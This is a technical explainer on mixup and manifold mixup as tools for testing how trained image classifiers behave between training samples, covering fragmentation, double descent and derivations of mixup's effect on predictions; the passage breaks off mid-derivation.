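# Mixup and manifold mixup as tests of how trained networks behave between training samples

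## What is mixup, and how can it test a network as well as train one?

Mixup is a method of training neural networks on blends of pairs of training examples. It picks two examples at random, blends them in some proportion, and blends their labels in the same proportion. A blend of two photographs looks like a double exposure. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) proposed the method in *mixup* as a way to raise accuracy on new data with little extra computation. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) describes mixup and its many related methods as widely adopted, with uses in computer vision, language processing and graph data.

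The same averaging can also test a trained network. The tester feeds the network blends of its training examples and looks at its predictions, without changing the network itself. The predictions show how the network behaves between its training examples, and several groups have tried to use that behaviour to predict how well the network will do on new data. Nearly all of their measurements come from image classifiers, so they may not carry over to other kinds of network, such as language models.

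### Classifiers and standard training

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses the classes cat, chicken and dog. Each training image has a one-hot label, a list of numbers with a 1 in the place of the true class and 0 everywhere else, so a cat is (1, 0, 0), a chicken (0, 1, 0) and a dog (0, 0, 1). The network computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into a list of the same length as the label, with positive numbers that add up to 1. In the chapter's example, the scores 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 become the probabilities 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10, so the network predicts chicken, the class with the highest probability.

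Writing labels as numbers makes it possible to average them. If "cat" is (1, 0, 0) and "dog" is (0, 0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0, 0.5), which can be read as a fifty-fifty prediction between cat and dog.

A network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the one before it. The list a layer produces for an input is called the input's hidden representation at that layer. Training adjusts the network's weights, which determine what every layer computes.

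To train the network one needs a measure of how wrong a prediction is. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy loss, which for a one-hot label is minus the logarithm of the probability on the true class. In the example above the loss is about 0.37 if the image really is a chicken, and about 2.30 if it is a dog. Standard training adjusts the weights to make the average loss over the training set as small as possible:

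$$R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here f is the network, ℓ is the loss, and (x_i, y_i) are the n training inputs with their labels. Training f to minimise its average loss on these pairs is called empirical risk minimisation.

Accuracy is the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly. Training accuracy is measured on the examples used to fit the network, and test accuracy on examples the developers held back. The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, so a network with 100% training accuracy and 93% test accuracy has a gap of 7 percentage points. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* describes a large gap as overfitting. Large image classifiers often reach nearly 100% training accuracy, so that figure doesn't help in choosing between them, and two networks with the same training accuracy can have quite different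 gaps.

Part of the reason is the formula for standard training. Each of the n terms in the sum involves the network's output at exactly one training point, so the sum doesn't depend on the output anywhere else. Zhang and colleagues point out that a network with about as many parameters as examples, or more, can make the sum tiny by memorising the examples. One of the networks they mention used a million parameters for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

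In their own experiments, they replaced half of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and trained a network in the standard way. By the end of training, the network had memorised almost all of the noise, with an error of 0.64% on the corrupted labels, and it misclassified 44.6% of correctly labelled test images. Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, still describe standard training as constraining the learned function at isolated points, with no data in the regions between them. The loss doesn't constrain the function in those regions, though the architecture and the training procedure also shape it there.

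### From points to neighbourhoods, and from neighbourhoods to mixtures

An obvious remedy is to train on points near the data as well. Chapelle, Weston and colleagues, in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, worked this out in 2000. They replaced each training point with a small cloud of probability around it and minimised the average loss over the clouds:

$$R_{vic}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \int \ell\big(f(x),\, y_i\big)\, dP_{x_i}(x)$$

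P_{x_i} is the distribution of points near example i. The simplest choice is a round Gaussian cloud, which adds random noise to the example. When the cloud's width is zero, this is the same as standard training. The cloud can also stretch in chosen directions. For a character-recognition system, it might consist of slightly shifted and rotated copies of each letter. The method helped on small datasets. With ten training examples from a breast cancer dataset, a linear classifier trained this way, with a cloud width fitted to each example, had an error of 9.6%, against 11.1% for the better of two support vector machines, a strong type of classifier at the time.

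Zhang and colleagues saw two problems with this recipe. First, someone has to decide what counts as a neighbour, and that decision depends on the data. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but a mirrored "b" is a "d". Second, every point in the cloud keeps the label of the example at its centre, so the recipe gives no information about the space between a cat and a dog.

Mixup settles both matters by using the other training examples to define the neighbourhood. Take two examples (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) and a mixing proportion λ between 0 and 1:

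$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)\, x_2, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda)\, y_2$$

The mixed input lies on the straight line between the two original inputs, λ sets its position, and the mixed label lies at the same position on the line between the two labels. The network then trains on the mixed pair with the usual loss. In effect, the training data fill the line segments between all pairs of examples, and the target changes at a steady rate along each segment. Mixup takes a few lines of code and adds very little computation, because the program mixes each small batch of examples with a shuffled copy of itself.

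For every batch, the program draws λ at random from the distribution Beta(α, α), which covers the numbers from 0 to 1 and whose shape depends on α. At α = 1, all values of λ are equally likely. When α is smaller than 1, most draws fall near 0 or 1, so one image dominates most blends. At α = 0.2, roughly two thirds of the blends give one of the two images more than 90% of the weight. As α approaches zero, the blending disappears and mixup becomes standard training. As α grows large, λ approaches one half, and the network trains only on equal averages of two images.

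The right amount of mixing seems to depend on the task. Zhang and colleagues used α = 1 on CIFAR-10, where the test error of one mid-sized network fell from 5.6% to 4.2%. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, values between 0.1 and 0.4 helped, but large values made the network underfit.

They also tested which parts of the method mattered. They trained each variant with two strengths of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, and took the better result. Standard training had a CIFAR-10 error of 5.18% and mixup 4.24%. Blending the images but keeping only the label of the more heavily weighted one gave 5.17%, essentially no gain over standard training. Blending only images of the same class gave 5.23%. The benefit in training seems to come from mixing different classes along with their labels. Both unsuccessful variants appear again later as designs for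 tests.

Zhang and colleagues call mixup "data-agnostic", meaning that it needs no knowledge of what the data depict. It works on any inputs that are lists of numbers of equal length, whether the numbers are pixels, sound frequencies or columns from a hospital database. When they tried it on one-second recordings of spoken commands, a larger network's test error dropped from 4.6% to 3.4%, but a smaller network's rose from 10.3% to 11.3%. Being data-agnostic therefore doesn't guarantee that mixup will help, or that the blended label will accurately describe the blended input.

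Manifold mixup, introduced by Verma, Lamb and colleagues in *Manifold Mixup* (2018), extends the averaging to hidden layers. It runs two examples through the network separately up to a chosen layer, averages their representations there with weights λ and 1−λ, and runs the average through the rest of the network. In training, it also averages the labels with the same weights. If the chosen layer is always the input, manifold mixup is the same as mixup.

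### Freezing the network

To use mixup as a test, the tester freezes a trained network's weights, mixes samples from the training set, runs the mixtures through the network and records the predictions. Zhang and colleagues did a small version of this in their original paper to illustrate what mixup training does. They evaluated two networks at points between random pairs of training images and counted a "miss" whenever the predicted class matched neither image's label.

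Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, used mixup to test networks that were already trained. They entered a competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, to predict the generalisation gaps of image classifiers from the trained networks and their training data alone. Their winning entry multiplied the error rate on mixed samples by a measure of how tightly the hidden representations of each class cluster together.

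Natekar and Sharma chose mixing because they wanted a disturbance that was both data-agnostic and controlled. It had to be data-agnostic because deciding which rotations or colour changes are harmless takes expert knowledge of each dataset. It had to be controlled because, if a disturbance makes images unlike anything in the training set, good and bad networks alike may answer more or less at random, and the test can't distinguish them. Mixing moves a sample towards another training sample, so the direction at least comes from the data. This second argument is looser than the first, since a half-and-half blend of a frog and a lorry doesn't resemble any photograph in the training set. That is one reason why Natekar and Sharma mixed only within a class.

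The mixup test is easy to confuse with the linear probe, a tool for studying the internal workings of networks, because the test checks behaviour along straight lines and people sometimes describe it as probing. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) defines the probe as a small linear classifier trained on the features of one layer, with the network itself left unchanged, to find out how well those features separate the classes. A high score means that the information is present in the layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that this doesn't mean the network uses the information to reach its decision. The mixup test trains nothing and uses the network's own final predictions on unusual inputs, though what those predictions mean is open to considerable doubt.

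Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) also apply the vicinal idea to evaluation, but without mixing images. In *Assessing Model Generalization in Vicinity*, they score each unlabelled test image together with similar test images.

### The choices a tester makes

Anyone who builds a test of this kind has to settle four things, and different answers give tests that measure different behaviour.

A mixup test can pair samples from the same class or from different classes. In same-class mixing, the expected answer is fairly clear because both samples share a label, so the network should classify a blend of two cat images as a cat. In different-class mixing, the path between the samples crosses a class boundary, and the network has to switch its answer somewhere along it.

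A tester must also choose the mixing proportion, either fixing a single λ, as Natekar and Sharma did with λ = 0.5, or testing many values to get a curve. Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021) did the latter in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, raising the share of the second sample in steps from 0 to one half. For pairs from different classes, they stopped just short of one half, because at an even split neither label is more correct than the other.

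The tester must also choose whether to mix at the input or at a hidden layer. Input mixing makes networks easy to compare, because every network receives the same blended images. Hidden layers are harder to compare, since the fifth layer of one design may not correspond to the fifth layer of another. For that reason, Natekar and Sharma used the first convolutional layer when comparing networks of varying shapes.

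The last choice, which answer counts as right, is the least obvious. For same-class pairs, it is the shared label. For different-class pairs, Schiff and colleagues accept only the label of the sample with the larger share, while the "miss" test accepts either label. Both methods use only the top class, not the probabilities. A stricter approach compares the whole output with a straight line. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, proposes plotting the logits against λ and checking whether they change roughly linearly. Medina and colleagues measure how far the prediction on a mixture departs from the weighted average of the network's predictions on the two original samples. This needs no labels, so a network can do well on it while being wrong about both originals, as long as it is consistently wrong.

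| Test | Pairs | Mixing proportion | Where | What counts as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | random | many values | input | predicted class is one of the two labels |
| Natekar and Sharma | same class | 0.5 only | input or first convolutional layer | predicted class is the shared label |
| Schiff and colleagues | same class or different classes | many values | input or first layer | predicted class is the label with the larger share |
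| Medina and colleagues | random | many values | input | output is close to the average of the network's own predictions |

### One mixture, trained on and then tested

Suppose the first sample is a photograph of a cat, the second is a photograph of a dog, and λ = 0.7. Each pixel of the mixture is 0.7 times the cat photograph's pixel plus 0.3 times the dog photograph's. A pixel with brightness 200 in the cat photograph and 100 in the dog photograph has brightness 170 in the mixture. The label is 0.7 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 0, 1), which is (0.7, 0, 0.3).

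Suppose the network predicts 50% cat, 30% chicken and 20% dog for this mixture. In a training step, the cross-entropy with the mixed label (0.7, 0, 0.3) is −0.7 ln 0.5 − 0.3 ln 0.2, or about 0.97. The gradient with respect to the cat, chicken and dog logits is the prediction minus the label, or (−0.2, +0.3, −0.1), so the update pushes the cat and dog scores up and the chicken score down. The loss is lowest, at about 0.61, when the prediction equals the label.

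A more confident network that outputs (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for the same mixture has a considerably higher loss, about 1.40, even though it puts nearly all the probability on the class with the larger share. Mixup training discourages such confidence on inputs between two classes.

Testing a network on the same mixture involves no gradient computation or weight updates. Under the larger-share rule, the expected answer is cat, so both networks pass. An answer of dog would have failed that rule but not counted as a "miss", while an answer of chicken would have failed the rule and counted as a miss.

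The two networks differ in how far they depart from a straight line. Suppose each outputs (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for the unmixed cat and (0.02, 0.02, 0.96) for the unmixed dog. The weighted average of those outputs is about (0.69, 0.01, 0.30). Medina and colleagues measure the departure from that average with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is zero when they are identical. The divergence is about 0.30 for the hesitant network and 0.76 for the confident one. The hesitant network, which put 30% on a chicken, is therefore clearly better by linearity, although the two have the same mixed-sample accuracy.

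## What do ordinarily trained networks do between their training samples?

Standard training constrains a network only at its training samples. To see how the network behaves between two samples, researchers can move the input from one to the other in small steps. At each step they record the predicted class, the confidence (the probability the network assigns to that class) and the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as the input changes.

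### A chain of straight pieces

Many image classifiers use an activation function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers alone. For any given input, each ReLU unit is either off, with output zero, or on, in which case it passes its number through. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies its input by fixed matrices and adds constants. Salman, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Quantifying Intrinsic Generalization of Deep ReLU Networks*, leave out the constants and write this as

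$$f(x) = W_L(x) \cdots W_1(x)\, x$$

Here f(x) is the list of logits, and W_l(x) is the weight matrix of layer l with the rows of the switched-off units set to zero. Now let x move along the line from x₁ to x₂, with t as the share of the second sample, and call the product of the matrices A:

$$f\big(x_1 + t(x_2 - x_1)\big) = A x_1 + t\, A (x_2 - x_1)$$

This is a straight line in t. When a unit switches, A changes and a new straight piece starts where the old one stopped. Each logit therefore consists of straight pieces joined at kinks, which the softmax turns into curves when it converts logits to probabilities.

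Standard training doesn't restrict the kinks between two samples. Suppose a two-class network has the following difference d between its cat score and its dog score on the way from a cat photograph (t = 0) to a dog photograph (t = 1):

$$d(t) = 6 - 40\max(0, t-0.2) + 80\max(0, t-0.5) - 100\max(0, t-0.8)$$

| Share of the dog photograph | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat score minus dog score | 6 | 6 | −6 | 6 | −6 |
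| Probability of "cat" | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

The loss on each of the two photographs is about 0.0025, so standard training has almost nothing left to correct. But the network assigns a 99.8% probability of "cat" to a blend that is 80% dog. The steepest piece here has a slope of −60, whereas a single straight piece from 6 to −6 would have a slope of −12. Swings like this can produce large gradients between samples.

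The walk still works on vision transformers, a newer type of image network. These don't split into exact straight pieces, because they multiply activations together and usually have a smoother activation function than ReLU.

### What happens on lines between random pairs

Zhang and colleagues made the first measurements of this kind for mixup by counting "misses", which are predictions between two training samples that match neither sample's label. On CIFAR-10, a network trained in the standard way had more misses and larger gradients between samples than one of the same design trained with mixup.

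That illustration compared one pair of networks, so it shows the direction of the difference but gives little idea of how general it is. The miss count is also a lenient measure, since the network in the table above goes from cat to dog, back to cat and back to dog with no misses.

Medina and colleagues later tested larger, newer networks. They took four classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned them without mixup on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), and ran them on blends of the training images. For each blend they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence from linear behaviour, as in the cat-and-dog example. The divergence was largest at an even blend for all four networks.

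| Network | Mean divergence over all λ | Divergence at an even blend | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 1.72 | 3.10 | 82.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 2.02 | 3.65 | 92.2% |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 2.26 | 4.05 | 91.5% |
| ResNet152V2 | 2.61 | 4.68 | 82.6% |

These departures are large compared with the divergence of 0.76 for the confident network in the cat-and-dog example. At an even blend, a network that is sure of both originals reaches about 4 if it puts 99% on one of the two classes and less than 0.01% on the other, or if it puts 98% on some third class and splits the rest between the two. The divergence can't distinguish these cases, but a miss count can.

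Linearity doesn't seem related to accuracy among these four networks, since the most linear and the least linear are almost equally accurate. Medina and colleagues connect the divergence with poor calibration, a mismatch between a network's confidence and its accuracy, but that link is also weak. ConvNeXt-Tiny is the most linear of the four but only the third best calibrated. Pretraining may explain part of the ranking, because ConvNeXt's designers used mixup in their ImageNet training and the two ConvNeXts may have kept some linearity from it.

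### Confidence far from the data

Verma and colleagues trained a network on a small set of points arranged in a two-dimensional spiral. They gave it a middle hidden layer of only two units so that they could plot both the input space and the hidden space. With standard training, the boundary between the classes was irregular, and the network was highly confident at practically every point in both spaces, including the hidden representations of inputs far from any training point.

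They then tried the usual remedies one at a time: weight decay, dropout (switching off random units during training), batch normalisation (rescaling each layer's activations) and adding noise to the inputs. None produced a broad region of low confidence between the classes, but mixup and manifold mixup both did. Manifold mixup also gave a smoother boundary and simpler hidden representations.

The straight pieces account for some of this. The cross-entropy loss on a correctly classified example keeps falling as the correct class's logit grows relative to the others, so standard training keeps widening the gap. A straight walk away from the data eventually passes its last kink, and after that every logit follows a single straight line. Unless the top two lines are parallel, the gap between them grows without limit and the confidence tends to 100%. This argument about the last piece holds for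 any ReLU network, but a two-dimensional toy example can't show how much it matters for photographs.

### Same-class pairs, and why lines aren't enough

Between two samples of the same class, a standard network often behaves much better. Salman and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on 1,000 images, either handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. They recorded the network's outputs along various lines and measured how far they could move from an input before the predicted class changed. Along the line from one digit to another of the same class, the correct class's score hardly changed and the prediction stayed correct.

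When the experiment was repeated with random labels, which the network can only memorise, validation accuracy on the digits was 10%, the level expected by chance, against about 90% with real labels. The outputs varied more along the lines than they did with real labels, but the network still gave every point between two same-label images their shared random label. The class stayed constant over almost identical distances with random and real labels. A network that has learned nothing useful can therefore pass a test that mixes same-class pairs, at least when the network is small and the images are few.

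Salman and colleagues found a difference between networks trained on true labels and on random labels that did not show up on the lines between pairs of images. They took three images with the same label and moved along the mid-lines of the triangle between them. The predicted class changed much sooner in the networks trained on random labels, although the difference shrank for images with more pixels.

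### Planes and fragmentation

*Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) extended the walk from lines to planes. Three images determine a plane, just as two determine a line. Any point in the triangle between them is a blend of the three, with weights that add up to 1. Somepalli and colleagues fed the network a grid of points from a rectangle around the triangle and coloured each point by its predicted class, which produced a map of the regions the network assigns to each class.

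Planes through real images are worth mapping because a network's predictions vary little elsewhere. When the researchers shuffled the pixels of three images and mapped the plane through the scrambled images, they found large uniform areas, often of a single class. They also proved that a sufficiently smooth network gives nearly the same output for almost all images made of random pixels.

The maps differ between types of network. On the plane through images of an aeroplane, a frog and a bird, a vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, another non-convolutional network, consistently predicted "automobile" in a patch, which is a miss because none of the three images shows one. The convolutional networks had no such patch. They were also far more accurate on CIFAR-10 (95% for ResNet-18, against 75% for the transformer), so the patch may have more to do with poor accuracy than with architecture.

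Mixup training changed the maps surprisingly little. ResNet-18 networks trained with and without mixup agreed on 77% of the points, and Somepalli and colleagues judged their maps to be almost the same. ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random starting weights agreed on about 84%. For the transformer, networks trained with and without mixup agreed more often (81%) than repeated runs did (75%). A map shows only the top class, so it misses any change in confidence, which may be mixup's main effect.

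Somepalli and colleagues count the connected regions in each map, so two separate patches of "frog" count as two. The network's fragmentation is the average count over many triplets. If the three images share a class and the network behaves well, the count is 1.

### Fragmentation and double descent

Fragmentation attracted attention because it rises and falls with test error in double descent, a phenomenon often seen in large networks. As a network gets bigger, test error first falls because the network can capture more of the pattern, then rises because the network starts to fit the noise. It then falls again, which departs from the textbook expectation. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can just about fit every training example.

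Somepalli and colleagues reproduced double descent by training ResNet-18 at many widths (the standard width is 64) on CIFAR-10, with 20% of the training labels changed to random wrong ones. Among the small networks, test error was lowest at width 4. It peaked at width 10 and fell as the networks got wider. Fragmentation, averaged over 1,000 triplets, also peaked sharply at width 10, and by width 20 the maps were smooth again. With clean labels, fragmentation had only a small peak near width 7 and test error showed no double descent, so fragmentation and test error don't always rise and fall together.

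The fragments at the threshold could have two causes. To fit every mislabelled image, the network has to assign the wrong class to a region around each one, and these regions could explain the poor test accuracy. Alternatively, the predictions of a network that can barely fit the data may fluctuate in ways that the fit doesn't require.

To decide between the two, Somepalli and colleagues measured how far one can move from an image in a random direction before the predicted class changes. From width 10 upwards this distance grew, even for the mislabelled images. The wrong regions around those images were therefore growing while test error fell, which points to the needless swings as the main cause. Networks near the threshold also disagreed more from one training run to the next, as one would expect if much of their behaviour between samples depends on the random starting weights.

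Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024), in *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, repeated the measurement on a different architecture, a plain network with four convolutional layers. They varied the width from 4 to 64 and trained each network on CIFAR-10 from three random starts, both with clean labels and with 10% of the labels randomly reassigned. For every network they used the same 500 triplets of training images, each from a single class, and evaluated 2,500 points on the plane through each triplet. Fragmentation again rose and fell with test error as the width grew, and was higher with corrupted labels.

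Large weights often accompany poor performance on new data, but weight size alone doesn't explain fragmentation. The overall size of the weights changed smoothly with width and had no peak at the threshold. The average weight in the first two layers did rise there, but it rose for both clean and corrupted labels, even though the two sets of networks differed in fragmentation.

Mouton and colleagues also followed three of the widths through training. After the first pass through the data, fragmentation, which they computed from training images alone, rose and fell with the error on held-out images. Before training, it was very low because a network with random weights tends to give almost every input the same class, so its map has hardly any borders. Low fragmentation is therefore a good sign only in a network that also fits its training data. They found the same rise and fall at hidden layers,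 and went on to use fragmentation to predict generalisation gaps.

### Larger networks and held-out images

On ImageNet, researchers have mostly tested networks between validation images, which the networks didn't train on, so the results are only indirect evidence about training samples. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) took 5,000 pairs of images, each pair from one class, and moved along the line between them in 250 steps with GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network. The median loss at the worst point on the line was 1.79, which corresponds to a probability of about 17% on the correct class. The loss there was higher than at the worse endpoint by a median of 0.47, so in a typical pair the probability of the correct class fell by a little over a third.

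Vrabel and colleagues removed the rise with very small changes to the image. They took the worst blend and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until the loss was low, allowing only changes at right angles to the line. In their main example, the adjustment amounted to a few per cent of the maximum pixel value, and the new image looked the same as the old one. This shows that a bad prediction on the straight line can be very close to a good one. It doesn't show that the network handles blends sensibly, because the method resembles the way attackers make adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes tailored to alter a prediction.

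Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tested six ImageNet classifiers on patches between four images that the network assigned to the same class. Only 6.5% of the 1,000 patches of direct blends stayed entirely in that class with DenseNet-121, an older convolutional network, compared with 41.5% with Swin-T, a transformer. When a patch failed, they divided it into smaller pieces and adjusted the stray points, and in all 6,000 cases they found a surface that stayed within the class at every point they checked. A patch can also fail when most of its points keep the class. In smaller networks trained on CIFAR-100, about 82% of the points on the direct patch kept the class.

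The three newest designs, Swin-T, ConvNeXt-Tiny and ViT-B/16, did far better on direct blends than the three older ones. Swaminathan and Akgün offer no architectural explanation, because each network had its own images and input scaling. Mixup could also be a factor, since the original ImageNet training recipes for Swin and ConvNeXt included it.

In a rare comparison from outside image classification, *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (2026) compares trained language models, including Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, with untrained copies that had random weights. Researchers injected weighted blends of two components into each model and measured at every layer where the resulting hidden state lay between the components' hidden states. In the untrained copies, this position stayed fairly close to the blend weight. In the trained models, it became increasingly step-like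 with depth, staying near one component and then jumping to the other as the blend weight changed. The difference between trained and untrained models generally widened with scale.

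## Why does mixup training make a network close to linear between samples?

Mixup gives a network targets on the straight lines between its samples, where standard training gives none. Zhang and colleagues argued informally that linear behavior between samples should reduce unnecessary oscillations and is about the simplest behavior a function can have there. Other researchers have since derived the effect. One derivation finds the best possible prediction at a blended input, and another works out what mixup adds to the standard loss near the real samples.

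### The best prediction at a blend

*Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-Style Training* (Chidambaram, Wang et al., 2021) derives the prediction that minimizes the mixup loss at a given input.

Take a fixed input z, and suppose that over a long training run several blends land on it or extremely close to it. Each arrives with its own mixed label. The cross-entropy loss is linear in the label, so the average loss at z depends only on the average of those labels, ȳ. If the network outputs the probabilities p_k there, the average loss is

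$$-\sum_k \bar y_k \log p_k \;=\; -\sum_k \bar y_k \log \bar y_k \;+\; \sum_k \bar y_k \log \frac{\bar y_k}{p_k}$$

The first sum on the right doesn't depend on the network. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the average label and the prediction, so the loss is lowest when the network predicts the average label of all the blends that equal z.

Suppose that z lies on the segment between one cat photograph and one dog photograph, and on no other segment. Every blend that produces z has the same λ and the same label, so the best prediction is a probability of λ for "cat" and 1−λ for "dog". Since λ changes linearly along the segment, the best prediction does too. If both photographs show cats, every blend is labeled "cat", so the best prediction is "cat" with probability 1 along the whole segment.

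Where two segments cross, the average label may lie on neither segment's line. Suppose z is a 70/30 blend of a cat and a dog, and also an even blend of a chicken and another dog, and training produces z equally often from each pair. With classes ordered cat, chicken, dog, the labels are (0.7, 0, 0.3) and (0, 0.5, 0.5), and their average is (0.35, 0.25, 0.4), which is on neither line. In general, a pair gets more weight in the average when its samples lie close together, because its blends are concentrated on a shorter segment, and when the Beta distribution often produces the λ that leads to z. Exact crossings should be rare among images, since two segments in a space of thousands of pixel values almost always miss each other, but a blend can still conflict with other data if it lands too near them.

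The derivation assumes that the network can choose its output at every point separately, which real networks can't do. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) illustrates the effect with a small example in which the only inputs are −1 and 1, and 25% of the examples at −1 are positive, against 75% at 1. Standard training of a logistic model, which has an S-shaped output, matches both frequencies exactly. The mixup targets lie on a straight line from 25% to 75%, but the S-curve deviates from that line. At 0.5, it gives 63.4%, while the average mixup label is 62.5%. Mixup training therefore produces a slightly flatter curve, which no longer matches the frequencies at the two real inputs.

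Mixup doesn't change the decision boundary of some simple models. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that, with high probability, a linear classifier trained on random Gaussian data learns the same boundary with or without mixup if the data have many more dimensions than examples. For 100 examples, their condition requires about 4,700 dimensions.

The choice of α matters too, because training constrains the network only at the blends it draws. Chidambaram and colleagues set α to an extreme value, 1024, which keeps λ within a few hundredths of one half. A ResNet-18 trained this way was hardly ever given a real image, yet its accuracy on the original training images of MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 came within 1% of standard training. They also proved that the midpoints of six or more points generally determine the points themselves, although this doesn't explain why a network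 learns them so quickly. But a network trained on midpoints has no targets on the rest of each segment, and nothing in the derivation makes it linear there.

Mixup therefore tends to put the decision boundary halfway between classes. On a line from a cat to a dog, the best prediction changes at the midpoint. Chidambaram and colleagues tested this on "two moons", a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. A small network with standard training separated the crescents almost entirely by horizontal position. The mixup networks, with α at 1 or 1024, learned a strongly curved boundary that followed the crescents.

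### Straight probabilities, curved log-odds

The derivation gives a straight line for the probability. The network, however, computes logits, and with two classes only the difference between them matters. This difference is the log-odds of the prediction. When the probability is λ, it equals

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

which is a curve. It is nearly straight around the middle and becomes steeper and steeper towards the ends. The table compares it with two networks whose log-odds are exactly straight. One runs from 6 to −6, like the endpoints of the zigzag network in the previous section. The other runs from 2.6 to −2.6, which is the straight line with the lowest mixup loss for a single pair when α = 1.

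| Weight of the cat photograph (λ) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best probability of "cat" under mixup | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| Log-odds of that probability | 0 | 0.85 | 2.20 | 4.60 | infinite |
| Probability if log-odds run straight from 6 to −6 | 50% | 92% | 99% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Probability if log-odds run straight from 2.6 to −2.6 | 50% | 74% | 89% | 93% | 93% |

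A network's probabilities and logits can't both be linear between two photographs. If the logits are linear, near-certain predictions for both photographs make the predictions for their blends overconfident, while sensible predictions for the blends leave a clean photograph of a cat with only a 93% probability of being a cat.

This affects a test that Diaz-Rodriguez's position paper proposed in May 2026 but did not carry out, based on the prediction that the logits of a mixup-trained network change "roughly linearly" with λ. That description is fair between λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.8, where the curve stays within 0.2 of a straight line, but a network that fitted the mixup targets perfectly would show a steep bend at each end of the plot. A tester could avoid the problem by using probabilities instead of logits, as Medina and colleagues did.

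Researchers who want logits to change linearly between samples add a separate loss for this. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes Logit Mixing Training, which pushes the logits of a blend towards the weighted average of the logits of its two originals. It adds this loss to the mixup loss and the standard loss. Judging by the table, the logit loss and the mixup loss agree fairly well in the middle of a segment and conflict near its ends.

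### Two ways to average predictions

In *Mixup Regularization*, El-Laham, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) interpret this difference probabilistically. They consider two ways of fusing the distributions predicted for the two original inputs. Linear pooling takes the weighted average of the probabilities. Log-linear pooling raises each distribution to the power of its weight, multiplies the two together and rescales the result to sum to 1.

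The network from the first section gives (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for the cat and (0.02, 0.02, 0.96) for the dog. With λ = 0.7, linear pooling gives (0.692, 0.013, 0.295) and log-linear pooling gives about (0.855, 0.035, 0.110). Both are reasonable meanings of "70% of the way to the cat", but their cat probabilities differ by 16 percentage points.

El-Laham and colleagues proved that log-linear pooling is the same as averaging the logits. Their method, ProbMix, runs each original input through the network separately and trains on the pooled prediction, so the network never receives a blended input. For logistic regression this is equivalent to ordinary mixup, because the logits are a linear function of the input, which makes the logits of a blend equal to the blend of the logits. A deep network's logits need not be linear between two samples. Ordinary mixup trains the network to be close to linear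 there, whereas ProbMix's loss depends only on the predictions at the samples themselves.

Unlike ordinary mixup, ProbMix puts no direct constraint on the region that a mixup test examines. On seven of eight small regression datasets, a probabilistic variant had the best score for the whole predicted distribution, ahead of standard training and the ordinary mixup methods. El-Laham and colleagues left images to future work.

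### What mixup adds to the loss near a sample

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), a different group from the inventors of mixup, gave another explanation in *How Does Mixup Help with Robustness and Generalization?* They rewrote the mixup loss as the standard loss plus penalties.

Their first step again uses the fact that the loss is linear in the label. Training on a blend with the label "70% cat, 30% dog" gives the same average loss as training on the same blend with the label "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30% of the time. If each blend is assigned to the parent whose label it carries, mixup amounts to taking an example, keeping its label, and moving its input a share t of the way towards another random example. This differs from the failed variant in the first section, where Zhang and colleagues always kept the label of the heavier image, because here the lighter image sometimes supplies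 the label.

Sorting the blends this way makes small moves more common than large ones. With α = 1, the average t is 1/3 and the average t² is 1/6.

The second step expands the loss in powers of t. For two classes, let f(x) be the log-odds, p_i the predicted probability for example i, y_i its label (0 or 1), and x̄ the average of all training inputs. Up to second order, the mixup loss is the standard loss plus three terms:

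$$R_1 = \frac{E[t]}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)\cdot(\bar x - x_i)$$

$$R_2 = \frac{E[t^2]}{2n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\; \underset{j}{\text{mean}}\,\big[\nabla f(x_i)\cdot(x_j - x_i)\big]^2$$

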